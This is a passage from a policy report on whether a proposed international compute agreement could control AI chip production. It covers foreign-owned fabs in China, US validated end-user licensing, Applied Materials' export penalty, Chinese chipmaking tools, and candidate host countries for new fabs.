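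TSMC's Nanjing plant has the smallest share in the table, but it may matter most for AI. It processes about 20,000 wafers a month at 16 and 12 nanometres and 40,000 at 28 and 22, according to a Taiwanese press report cited by TrendForce. TSMC used its 12-nanometre process to make Nvidia's V100, a 2017 AI processor about an eighth as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If half the chips on each wafer worked, 8,000 V100s would take about 270 wafers, less than half a day of the plant's output at 16 and 12 nanometres. Running at half their peak speed, those V100s would reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. The plant now mostly makes products such as car chips, and producing AI processors there would also require a chip design and high-bandwidth memory.

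SK Hynix has upgraded its Wuxi plant to the 1a generation of DRAM, which Samsung has used in high-bandwidth memory. In South Korea, SK Hynix prints part of this chip with an EUV scanner, which it can't bring into China. Korean newspapers reported in 2024 that it planned to ship half-finished wafers from Wuxi to Korea for the EUV step and then ship them back. If so, the Wuxi plant can't do one step of its best process and would be less useful to anyone who seized it.

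### Validated end-user status

Suppliers to a foreign-owned fab in China normally need a US licence for each controlled shipment. In 2007 BIS created an alternative called validated end-user status, open to plants in China and India. A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce vets the plant once. After that, any supplier can send it the approved kinds of goods without an individual licence.

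The Korean plants came to depend on this status after the American rules of October 2022. BIS first gave their owners a one-year waiver, then widened the status they already held. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2023), Samsung could bring to Xi'an any item under US jurisdiction that it needed to make NAND, and SK Hynix could bring to Wuxi any such item that it needed to make DRAM. Both permissions excluded EUV equipment and its parts, software and technology. Dalian had a separate entry under its previous owner, Intel. TSMC's Nanjing plant also had the status, which the company described in its 2024 annual report as a permanent authorisation.

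In return, the plants accepted conditions that resemble an inspection agreement. The BIS rule lets a plant in China use the goods only for civil purposes, and only at a site the company owns or effectively controls. The plant can't transfer a machine without US permission. This test of control avoids some of the problems with the 50% ownership rule, because a company can't satisfy it with shares alone. The owner also signs a certificate agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) adds that the US government must approve the plant's customers in advance, and that applicants must meet requirements for protecting technology.

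Officials learn a good deal about the machines from these conditions, but fairly little about the chips. Companies that re-export goods to a plant must report the quantity, value and type of those goods each year, but the rule doesn't require a count of the wafers the plant processes. Approving customers is a partial substitute for a count, but it would not show whether a plant had made 300 extra wafers for somebody else.

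### From standing permission to yearly licences

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it was ending the arrangement. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a loophole left by the Biden administration and objected that no American-owned fab had the same privilege. It did not accuse the Korean companies of breaking any condition. BIS said it would license what the existing fabs needed to keep running but did not intend to license expansion or technology upgrades.

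The formal rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on December 31 and covered Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. BIS expected it to add 1,000 licence applications a year. TSMC lost its status for Nanjing at the same time, within a year of the annual report that described this permanent authorisation.

Just before the deadline, officials replaced the status with annual licences. The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix each got one. TSMC got one too, and its suppliers still don't need individual licences, according to a company statement quoted in Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025). The main changes are an expiry date every December and a limit on quantities.

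The ban on upgrades seems to have been looser in practice than on paper. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi'an to 236-Layer NAND; SK hynix Eyes Dalian Upgrade* (March 2026) cited Korean reports that Samsung had finished the first phase of converting its Xi'an plant from 128-layer to 236-layer memory and was preparing a move to 286 layers. Samsung may have brought in most of the machines while it still had the old status, or officials may have approved more than they had said they would. SK Hynix also sent machines from its Korean plants to China in 2025, when its investment in Wuxi roughly doubled.

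The United States has a reason to allow some upgrades. China's leading NAND maker is already mass-producing 294-layer chips, according to the same Korean reports. If the United States froze the foreign plants at 128 layers, they would lose customers to a Chinese company that admits no American inspectors. A compute agreement could make the same mistake by restricting monitored capacity more tightly than unmonitored capacity.

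Dalian has been harder to settle. SK Hynix finished a second building there in 2023 but never filled it because memory prices had fallen, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). In 2026 it asked to install American machines in the empty space. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State and argued that more output from Dalian would help pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, maintained that no more American machines should go to China to expand or upgrade plants. On December 4, officials in New York confirmed that Solidigm had dropped its plan for the New York plants, according to TechSpot's *Solidigm has scrapped its $45 billion NAND plant in New York* (2026).

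*美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, a Korean news article (권, 2026), reports that the licences for 2027 had not arrived by December 9. It adds that the MATCH Act provisions in the new US defence bill would spare existing plants in China whose owner and ultimate parent company are based outside the countries of concern. These plants would still need their yearly licences.

### Could inspectors rely on plants like these?

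If a compute agreement left out China, its members would have to decide how to treat the foreign-owned fabs there. The MIRI draft makes no exception for them, so each order for a new machine would face a presumption of denial, as an order from SMIC would. Members could instead keep supplying these plants in exchange for inspections, as the United States did under validated end-user status.

This would give the members leverage over the owner. Samsung has its headquarters, most of its fabs and many of its customers in countries likely to join, and it would risk all of them by making forbidden chips in Xi'an. The owner's engineers also know what each production line is running. UMC left Fujian Jinhua within days in 2018 because it had so much business elsewhere, and the same concern should deter Samsung and TSMC from making forbidden chips.

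The members would have much less leverage over the host. US officials can't inspect a plant in Xi'an unless China's commerce ministry agrees to each check, and for years the ministry often delayed them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days it could add the company to the Entity List. China then allowed more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies and institutions off the unverified list. The threat worked because those buyers wanted American goods, so it would work less well on a host that had found other suppliers.

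The host government can also give the owner orders. When SK Hynix bought Intel's plant in Dalian, China's competition regulator made its approval conditional on steady output of certain storage drives, and TrendForce cites a Korean report that this condition still affects the company's decisions there. If members of an agreement told SK Hynix to cut production at the plant, it could not both obey them and keep its commitments to China. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, and thinks American policy is giving them reason to listen.

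The way the status ended is probably the biggest obstacle to copying it. Nobody had accused the Korean companies of a breach, but they lost their permission because it seemed unfair to American companies. If a plant can lose its supplies while obeying every condition, its owner and host country have less reason to accept those conditions. An agreement could deal with this by fixing the terms for, say, ten years and allowing members to withdraw supplies only after inspectors find a violation.

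Inspections of the plant would also miss people who leave it. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of stealing a Samsung fab's plans to build a copy 1.5 kilometres from the Xi'an plant. The executive denied the charge. The project collapsed when its investor pulled out.

### If the host seized the plant

China has never seized a foreign chip fab, but two disputes suggest how a seizure might unfold. In 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss its chief executive. He stayed for almost two years because he held the official seal that a Chinese company needs for its legal documents. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, and the Chinese unit told employees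 that they could ignore instructions from the Dutch head office. The head office then stopped sending wafers, and the unit looked for Chinese wafers instead.

A government could therefore take over a plant in practice without formally seizing it. It would mostly need local managers willing to cooperate, and the engineers at the Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs are largely local people who have run the lines for years. The earlier cases suggest such a plant would keep working for some time, as YMTC did, rather than stop within months, as Jinhua did.

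SMIC's experience suggests the same. It bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and BIS reported in 2026 that many were still running. The comparison is imperfect because Applied requested hundreds of licences to keep supplying SMIC and presumably got some, while a seized plant would probably get none. But the plant's new managers could take parts from idle machines and buy others from third countries. They could also abandon the plant and move its best scanners to a Chinese fab.

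Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded. The plants in China have no EUV scanners, and it is not publicly known whether ASML could remotely disable an immersion scanner. The supplying countries could at least make a seizure less rewarding by using software keys that expire after a few weeks and by limiting the stock of parts at each site. The quantity limits in the annual licences may already limit stocks to some extent, since a plant that can import only a year's worth of light-source chambers can't build up a five-year supply.

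### Machines built in Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea

Applied Materials and KLA build machines in Singapore, and Lam Research has a very large factory in Malaysia. The companies moved there mainly to cut costs and be near customers and parts makers. But the move also affected which export rules applied, because US law treats machines made abroad differently.

All goods made in the United States stay under US export rules wherever they go. Before December 2024, a foreign-made machine usually came under those rules only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Labour and design work done in California didn't count towards that share. For example, if a company built a $5 million etching machine in Malaysia with $1 million of controlled American parts, the American share was 20%, so its Malaysian subsidiary could generally ship the machine to SMIC without a US licence.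 Malaysia had no equivalent rule. US restrictions on what Americans do abroad covered a company's foreign branches, but not subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

The rules BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) closed most of this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule in two ways. One version covers listed advanced machines going to any country under a US arms embargo. The other covers many more ordinary machines, but only if the buyer is one of a group of named companies. Fenwick, an American law firm, notes that the second version covers shipments to SMIC. The Malaysian etcher would now need a licence because of the chips inside it.

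Both versions exempt machines shipped from 33 countries. They include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union, which either had similar controls or seemed likely to adopt them. Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel are not exempt. Because the exemption depends on where the machine ships from, an American toolmaker might still benefit from building in an exempt country, although the limits on American content would apply there too.

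### How Applied Materials supplied SMIC through South Korea

Applied Materials tried to use a foreign subsidiary in this way before the rules changed, but misread the law. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, from February 2026, describes the case in unusual detail. The case involved ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Applied made them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sold them to SMIC without a licence while that was legal.

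In the spring of 2020, Applied's trade compliance staff expected restrictions on SMIC and began to discuss a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would start building each machine, and a subsidiary in South Korea that had until then mostly refurbished old implanters would finish it and ship it to China. On September 25, BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to sell such machines to SMIC. The next day, a manager wrote that the company needed "to go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

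Applied sought licences while preparing the Korean route. It worried that foreign competitors would take the business while it waited, and a manager wrote in January 2021 that several were "knocking on their door". The implanters brought in $112–150 million a year, and losing SMIC as a customer would have cost more than $1 billion a year. SMIC was also pressing Applied, because a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing subsidiaries.

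The first machine left Korea in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied had shipped parts of 54 implanters, worth about $118 million, and tried to ship two more, which brought the total to roughly $126 million.

Applied's trade compliance staff had assumed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign goods. They used a checklist for this, which focused heavily on hours of labour, to override the automatic block on shipments to SMIC. But that test comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. Applied had started building the machines in Massachusetts and sent nearly all the remaining parts from there, so BIS treated the machines as American throughout.

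The outer casing of each implanter and the unit that feeds wafers into it came from Singapore. BIS accepted that both were outside its control, though nobody could safely run the machine without them. If Applied had built the rest in Korea from mostly non-American parts, the whole machine might well have been legal to sell under the old rules. A company could therefore be penalized for moving only part of its production abroad, when moving more of it might have made the sale legal.

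The company agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS said this was the legal maximum and that the employees responsible had left. Applied must also carry out two audits of its exports to China, but the settlement does not require it to recover the implanters. It could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. The fine was about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue and a quarter of what it expected to lose each year without SMIC.

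The order doesn't explain how the investigation began. Applied told investors that in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent it a subpoena about shipments to China. BIS's own enforcement office carried out the investigation that led to the penalty. By then officials had dozens of Applied's licence applications for SMIC, and they could get internal emails and shipping papers because the company was in the United States. They would have had neither advantage with a toolmaker based in a non-member state. Even so, the penalty came almost five years after the first shipment.

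### How many people do the checking

BIS is a small agency for the job. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, both less than the fine Applied paid. That money covers licensing, rule-making and enforcement for every kind of export, from aircraft parts to software.

In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. One of them, based in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia, where American toolmakers have some of their largest factories and officials worry about the diversion of AI chips. BIS staff completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time. For each check, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and what they are for.

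Even if a quarter of those visits were to check chipmaking equipment, that would be about 375 a year. A single large fab has hundreds of machines, and a visit confirms only that a machine was there on that day. The checks can catch front companies with empty offices, but an agreement would need inspectors who stayed at the plant to find out what the machines were making.

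## China as a second source of chipmaking machines

Withholding machines from a fab works only if the fab can't buy them elsewhere. China is the one country outside the current controls that could become another supplier. Its toolmakers already sell good machines for some steps of chipmaking but offer very little for others.

### What Chinese fabs buy at home

Estimates of how far Chinese fabs rely on Chinese machines vary, partly because they measure different things. The Chinese analysis firm JW Insights, cited by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, puts domestic toolmakers' share at about 23% of equipment sales in China but 35% of the machines that fabs installed. The installed share was about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. If the 23% and the 35% describe the same machines, the average Chinese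 machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That would fit an industry that sells many fairly simple machines and hardly any scanners.

The table's figures are estimates for 2025. The shares of the Chinese market come from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). The world shares come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

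| Type of machine | Chinese makers' share in China | Their share worldwide | Leading Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Over 30% | 12.6% | Hwatsing |
| Etching and cleaning | Over 30% | 10.2% | AMEC, Naura, ACM Research |
| Deposition | Over 30% | 9.8% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Inspection and measurement | About 12% | No figure | Skyverse, Jingce |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 0.2% | SMEE, Aishengna |

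Polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between layers, are among the less complex machines in a fab. Etching is harder, and China's progress there is more impressive. 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026), a Chinese article, cites figures from the research firm MIR showing that Chinese suppliers' share of spending on etching machines in China rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. Their share of spending on cleaning machines rose from 23% to 30%.

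The total for deposition doesn't show how weak China is in atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film almost atom by atom and matters most for advanced chips. Naura's share of the world market for one common deposition method rose from 1% to 10% between 2019 and 2024, according to an earlier CSET analysis, but Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition in 2024. China is also weak in inspection machines. A fab can run with poor ones, but its engineers will take longer to find out why chips fail.

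Tom's Hardware (2026) gives a much higher figure for lithography, 18%, apparently from China's chip industry association. This is hard to reconcile with the table's 0.2% of the world market. China accounted for a third of ASML's system sales in 2025, so 0.2% of the world market would be less than 1% of the Chinese market. The association is probably including lithography machines for packaging, which are the ones Chinese firms sell best.

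Naura is the largest Chinese toolmaker. It had revenue of about $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, while KLA took in $3.4 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, so Tom's Hardware's ranking of Naura as fifth in the world, ahead of KLA, looks wrong. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, has attracted more publicity. It presented about 30 machines for etching, deposition and measurement at a trade fair in March 2025. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay that is generally optimistic about Chinese toolmakers, describes SiCarrier's scale, revenue and customer list as unverified.

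The memory maker YMTC is a good test of what these companies can do together, because it lost access to American machines in 2022. According to American Affairs, YMTC already has a production line for advanced memory that uses only Chinese machines. But *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reported in November that YMTC was aiming for 70% Chinese machines and still needed foreign ones for its advanced memory. The second account is more recent and seems more likely.

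### Immersion scanners

SMEE has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002. Its most advanced scanner on sale is a dry one, which doesn't use a film of water, for chips of the 90-nanometre generation. In 2023 it announced an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, but no fab has put one into service.

A newer company has now overtaken it. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the maker of China's first immersion scanners to enter production. Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. It reportedly planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to HotHardware's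 *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

Potkin's anonymous source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Chinese machine can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures, but nobody has published its speed or how precisely it lines up the layers. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng version with an ASML model from 2008.

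Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history to make two estimates of when Chinese scanners will be in large-scale commercial use. The first is based on the 30 years between the first experimental DUV scanner in 1988 and the start of TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second is based on Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which resembles what ASML had in 2007. ASML then needed another eight to eleven years.

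| Milestone | Counting from the start of the industry | Counting from a comparable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV scanners for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These estimates are rough because they rest on one company's history. China could be faster, since it knows which of ASML's experiments failed and can hire ASML's former engineers. It could be slower, since its suppliers have less experience than ASML's and its fabs prefer Dutch machines when they can get them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. Low and colleagues advise ignoring announcements and watching whether fabs use the machines on real wafers.

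A Chinese scanner could undermine a compute agreement before it is good enough for large-scale commercial use. A scanner that exposed 100 wafers an hour, less than a third as many as ASML's best, and was out of service half the time would still make 36,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 50 exposures and holds 60 large processors, 90% of which fail, that is 720 wafers and about 4,300 working processors a month. No commercial fab would want such a machine, but if it lined up the layers well enough to make 7-nanometre chips at all, it could soon supply enough of them to break the MIRI draft's training limit.

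### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the machine by copying ASML's. China's wider recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

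By December 2025 the Chinese prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

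The account depends on anonymous sources, and an American Affairs essay questions parts of it. The essay reports that industry observers had seen no independent proof that the prototype produced light. It also points out that, besides a scanner, a fab needs special light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks for EUV. The leading makers of machines for writing those masks are Intel's IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare. Even so, in the essay's best case, which it calls speculative, China makes small numbers of chips with EUV by 2027.

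That now looks unlikely. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which it expected to mass-produce in three to five years (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's sources deliver roughly 600 watts, so with everything else equal, a scanner with the Chinese source would take about 40 times as long to expose each wafer.

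Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that controls were pointless. His view could be biased because South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, but the 15-watt figure supports his scepticism.

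### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

Chinese scanners still contain important foreign parts. The Shenzhen team took components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Two of Reuters' sources said the prototype also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Aishengna's immersion scanner relies on Japanese components, and according to Tom's Hardware, delays in getting parts limit production to about five machines in 2026. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) warns that slow component deliveries could also delay revenue for makers of simpler machines.

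The Chinese company SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for fabs are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, makes a similar claim for its light source. These percentages depend heavily on what each company counts, and the rest may include the lens or the laser. China also has to import materials used with scanners. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings the country uses even for older DUV machines, according to Low and colleagues.

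ASML's contracts already forbid its main suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, and it owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. American rules also restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers, but they usually don't cover a Japanese bearing or lens. In 2025 the House of Representatives' China committee recommended restricting components that China could use to build its own machines. The MATCH Act as introduced would have gone furthest, by covering every plant of a Chinese toolmaker.

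Such a control would work best for a short list of parts that only a few companies make, such as scanner lasers, projection optics and the machines that write EUV masks. It would work much less well for pumps, valves and motors, because many industries buy them and a customs officer can't tell which machine they are for, as the Khan network showed. Japan would have to take part, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. The control would also have to cover used machines, since Reuters found old ASML lithography equipment on a Chinese auction site in October 2025.

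### Do the controls speed up substitution?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML still sells a great deal to China, so it has an interest in saying so.

According to an essay in American Affairs, Chinese fabs avoided domestic machines before October 2022 if they could buy American or Japanese ones, because a bad machine can ruin many wafers. That left Chinese toolmakers with few chances to find and fix faults under real production conditions. Once the United States cut off YMTC, the chipmaker had to work with the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura, and both improved quickly. The essay concludes that Washington can now hold back Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing the controls.

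Supporters of the controls answer that China was going to develop its own chipmaking machines anyway. The government backed SMEE in 2002, started a second lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. AMEC's sales have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The controls also seem to have delayed China. People with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

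Controls can bring Chinese toolmakers more customers while leaving those customers with worse machines, so both sides can be right. CSET, which takes a similar view, describes China's effort as long-standing and thinks the controls accelerated it.

The growth in Chinese toolmakers' market share since 2022 can't show how much the controls contributed, because other factors also raised it. Since late 2025, Chinese officials have pressed fabs to buy at least half the machines for new capacity from domestic suppliers. A worldwide equipment shortage has also recently brought Chinese toolmakers more customers. Comparing types of machine doesn't help much either. Lithography machines have faced the strictest controls and have been replaced the least by Chinese alternatives, but they are also the hardest to copy.

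A more informative test would compare two Chinese memory fabs of similar age, only one of which can still buy American etching machines. If the restricted fab bought far more Chinese machines than the other, the controls would probably be the reason. If both bought about the same number, government pressure would be a better explanation, although the unrestricted fab might also be preparing for controls it expected.

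Relaxing the controls would be an even better test. If the United States let CXMT buy American machines again and CXMT went back to Lam Research, that would suggest the controls had been causing the switch to Chinese machines. If CXMT kept buying from AMEC, lifting the controls would no longer slow Chinese toolmakers much, whatever had caused their growth.

The controls have probably sped up China's replacement of foreign etching, deposition and cleaning tools with its own. The case that they have backfired in lithography is much weaker. Refusing the EUV licence in 2019 may well have made China's own EUV project more urgent, but seven years later that project has produced no chips. If ASML had been free to sell EUV scanners to Chinese fabs, they would probably have dozens by now.

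### Do Chinese toolmakers supply other countries?

There is little public evidence that Chinese toolmakers sell machines abroad on any scale. AMEC says that fabs "worldwide" had installed more than 8,800 of its processing chambers by June 2026, on over 220 production lines, but it doesn't say how many are outside China. CSET's data don't record where each machine was sold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) describes Chinese toolmakers as largely serving their home market.

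The market shares are also consistent with Chinese companies exporting few of their etching and cleaning machines. China buys about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment. If Chinese companies supplied 30% of the etching and cleaning machines sold there and exported none, they would have about 11% of the world market for those machines, close to their actual share of 10.2%.

There are some exceptions. Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, has machines in some overseas fabs. TSMC reportedly stopped using Chinese machines in its 2-nanometre fabs in 2025, which implies it had some before. Chinese companies have also bought older fabs abroad, as SMIC did in Italy in 2016. But none of these cases is close to equipping an entire new fab in a third country.

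Chinese toolmakers can hardly keep up with orders at home, and they are competing hard on price. Nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, but their profit margins mostly didn't rise, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*. If demand at home slowed, they would have cheap machines to sell and good reason to look for customers abroad. Yole Group has compared their position with the early years of China's solar panel makers, which went on to dominate the world market.

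### If China is a founding member

If China joined the agreement at the start, its toolmakers would face the same rules as ASML and Applied Materials. A non-member would then have to find used scanners or build its own.

Monitoring China's scanners would be fairly easy at first, because inspectors would have to watch one company that hopes to build 20 a year. The other machines would take more work, because AMEC alone makes 54 types and China has many small toolmakers. Chinese officials want to merge many of them, which would also help inspectors.

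Secret projects would be a bigger problem. The public first heard of the Shenzhen prototype months after the team had finished it. Members would have to insist that China declare such projects, and they would need their own intelligence to check its declarations.

China might also find the terms hard to accept. The MIRI draft restricts research on better ways to make AI chips, so China would probably have to stop its EUV project, while Taiwan, South Korea and the United States kept the EUV scanners they already have. China could reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps ASML machines in fabs that inspectors monitor, but it might keep those machines if it later left the agreement.

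### If China stays out

If China stayed out of the agreement, it could already supply a friendly government with most of the machines for a fab that makes older chips. Scanners would be the hardest to supply, because China would have to give up some of Aishengna's first machines or some of its own ASML machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so it could spare a few, but each one it gave up would reduce its own chip output. It would be more likely to give them up for a close ally than for money.

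ASML's engineers might notice that a scanner was missing when they next came to service it. If members stopped servicing Chinese fabs, as the original MATCH Act proposed for many of them, China's machines would wear down, but members would lose this way of knowing where the machines were.

Members could also limit the danger by restricting the Japanese parts that Aishengna needs, or by offering China a separate deal on exports, as the nuclear suppliers did with France. China would give up little by promising not to export scanners while it has none to spare.

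Leaving China out of an agreement would become a bigger problem over time. If such an agreement began in 2028, the forecast by Low and colleagues implies that Chinese immersion scanners would be good enough to equip a commercial 7-nanometre fab in any country four to ten years later. Advanced AI might shorten that time by helping with software and simulation, and the agreement would not limit China's use of it. According to the MIRI draft, the halt it proposes might have to last for decades, which is longer than the forecast gives.

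## Could a consortium build an AI chip plant in a non-member state?

China might equip a fab for a close ally, but a non-treaty consortium would more likely build in a country with money or ambition and no advanced fab of its own. Several such countries have tried to attract foreign chipmakers. None is known to be building a fab that could make a modern AI processor, and the obstacles they have faced might also hinder a consortium outside a compute agreement.

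### The candidate hosts

The most ambitious plan was to build fabs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung were considering it. According to The Decoder, the UAE would have paid for the fabs, largely through Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala, and the United States would have overseen operations. TSMC's complex alone might have cost more than $100 billion. Taiwan News reported that the talks were at an early stage, faced technical obstacles and might come to nothing.

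The idea came back in 2025, when TSMC met Steve Witkoff, the US envoy to the Middle East, and officials of MGX, another Abu Dhabi state investor, to discuss a complex of six fabs, according to Verdict. TechSpot's *TSMC is once again in talks with US officials* pointed out that the UAE lacked skilled chip workers. That June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had no plans for a fab in the region because it had no customers there (Wu, 2025).

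The plan doesn't seem to have been revived since. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) values the region's chip projects at $833 million, about 0.05% of the $1.68 trillion planned worldwide, so the total can't include anything like TSMC's complex. Gulf states are prioritizing chip design and assembly. Saudi Arabia's National Semiconductor Hub, launched in 2024, mainly tries to attract companies that design chips and pay others to make them.

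The UAE does have a large stake in chipmaking abroad through Mubadala, the main shareholder in GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. According to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the company will run two plants under the deal, and the US government will take a further 4% of it. But GlobalFoundries' fabs and engineers are outside the UAE and subject to other governments' laws.

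In India, Tata Electronics is building a fab at Dholera in Gujarat for about $11 billion, using production processes from the Taiwanese company PSMC. It plans to make 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres and older, a technology suited to chips for cars and appliances. Malaysia packages and tests roughly an eighth of the world's chips, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the British designer Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Malaysia's own fabs make only older and simpler chips.

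A consortium could combine Gulf money, Indian chip designers and Malaysian packaging workers, but it would still lack a scanner, an advanced production process and high-bandwidth memory.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The UAE and India have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE followed within weeks (Hudson Institute, 2026). India signed on February 20, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the group had 24 members by then and called it "very flexible" (Prokerala,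 *AI security*, 2026).

In November, the United States, India and eight other members signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the members will pay for and monitor their commitments, and mentions a proposed fund of $250 million, which would buy about one EUV scanner.

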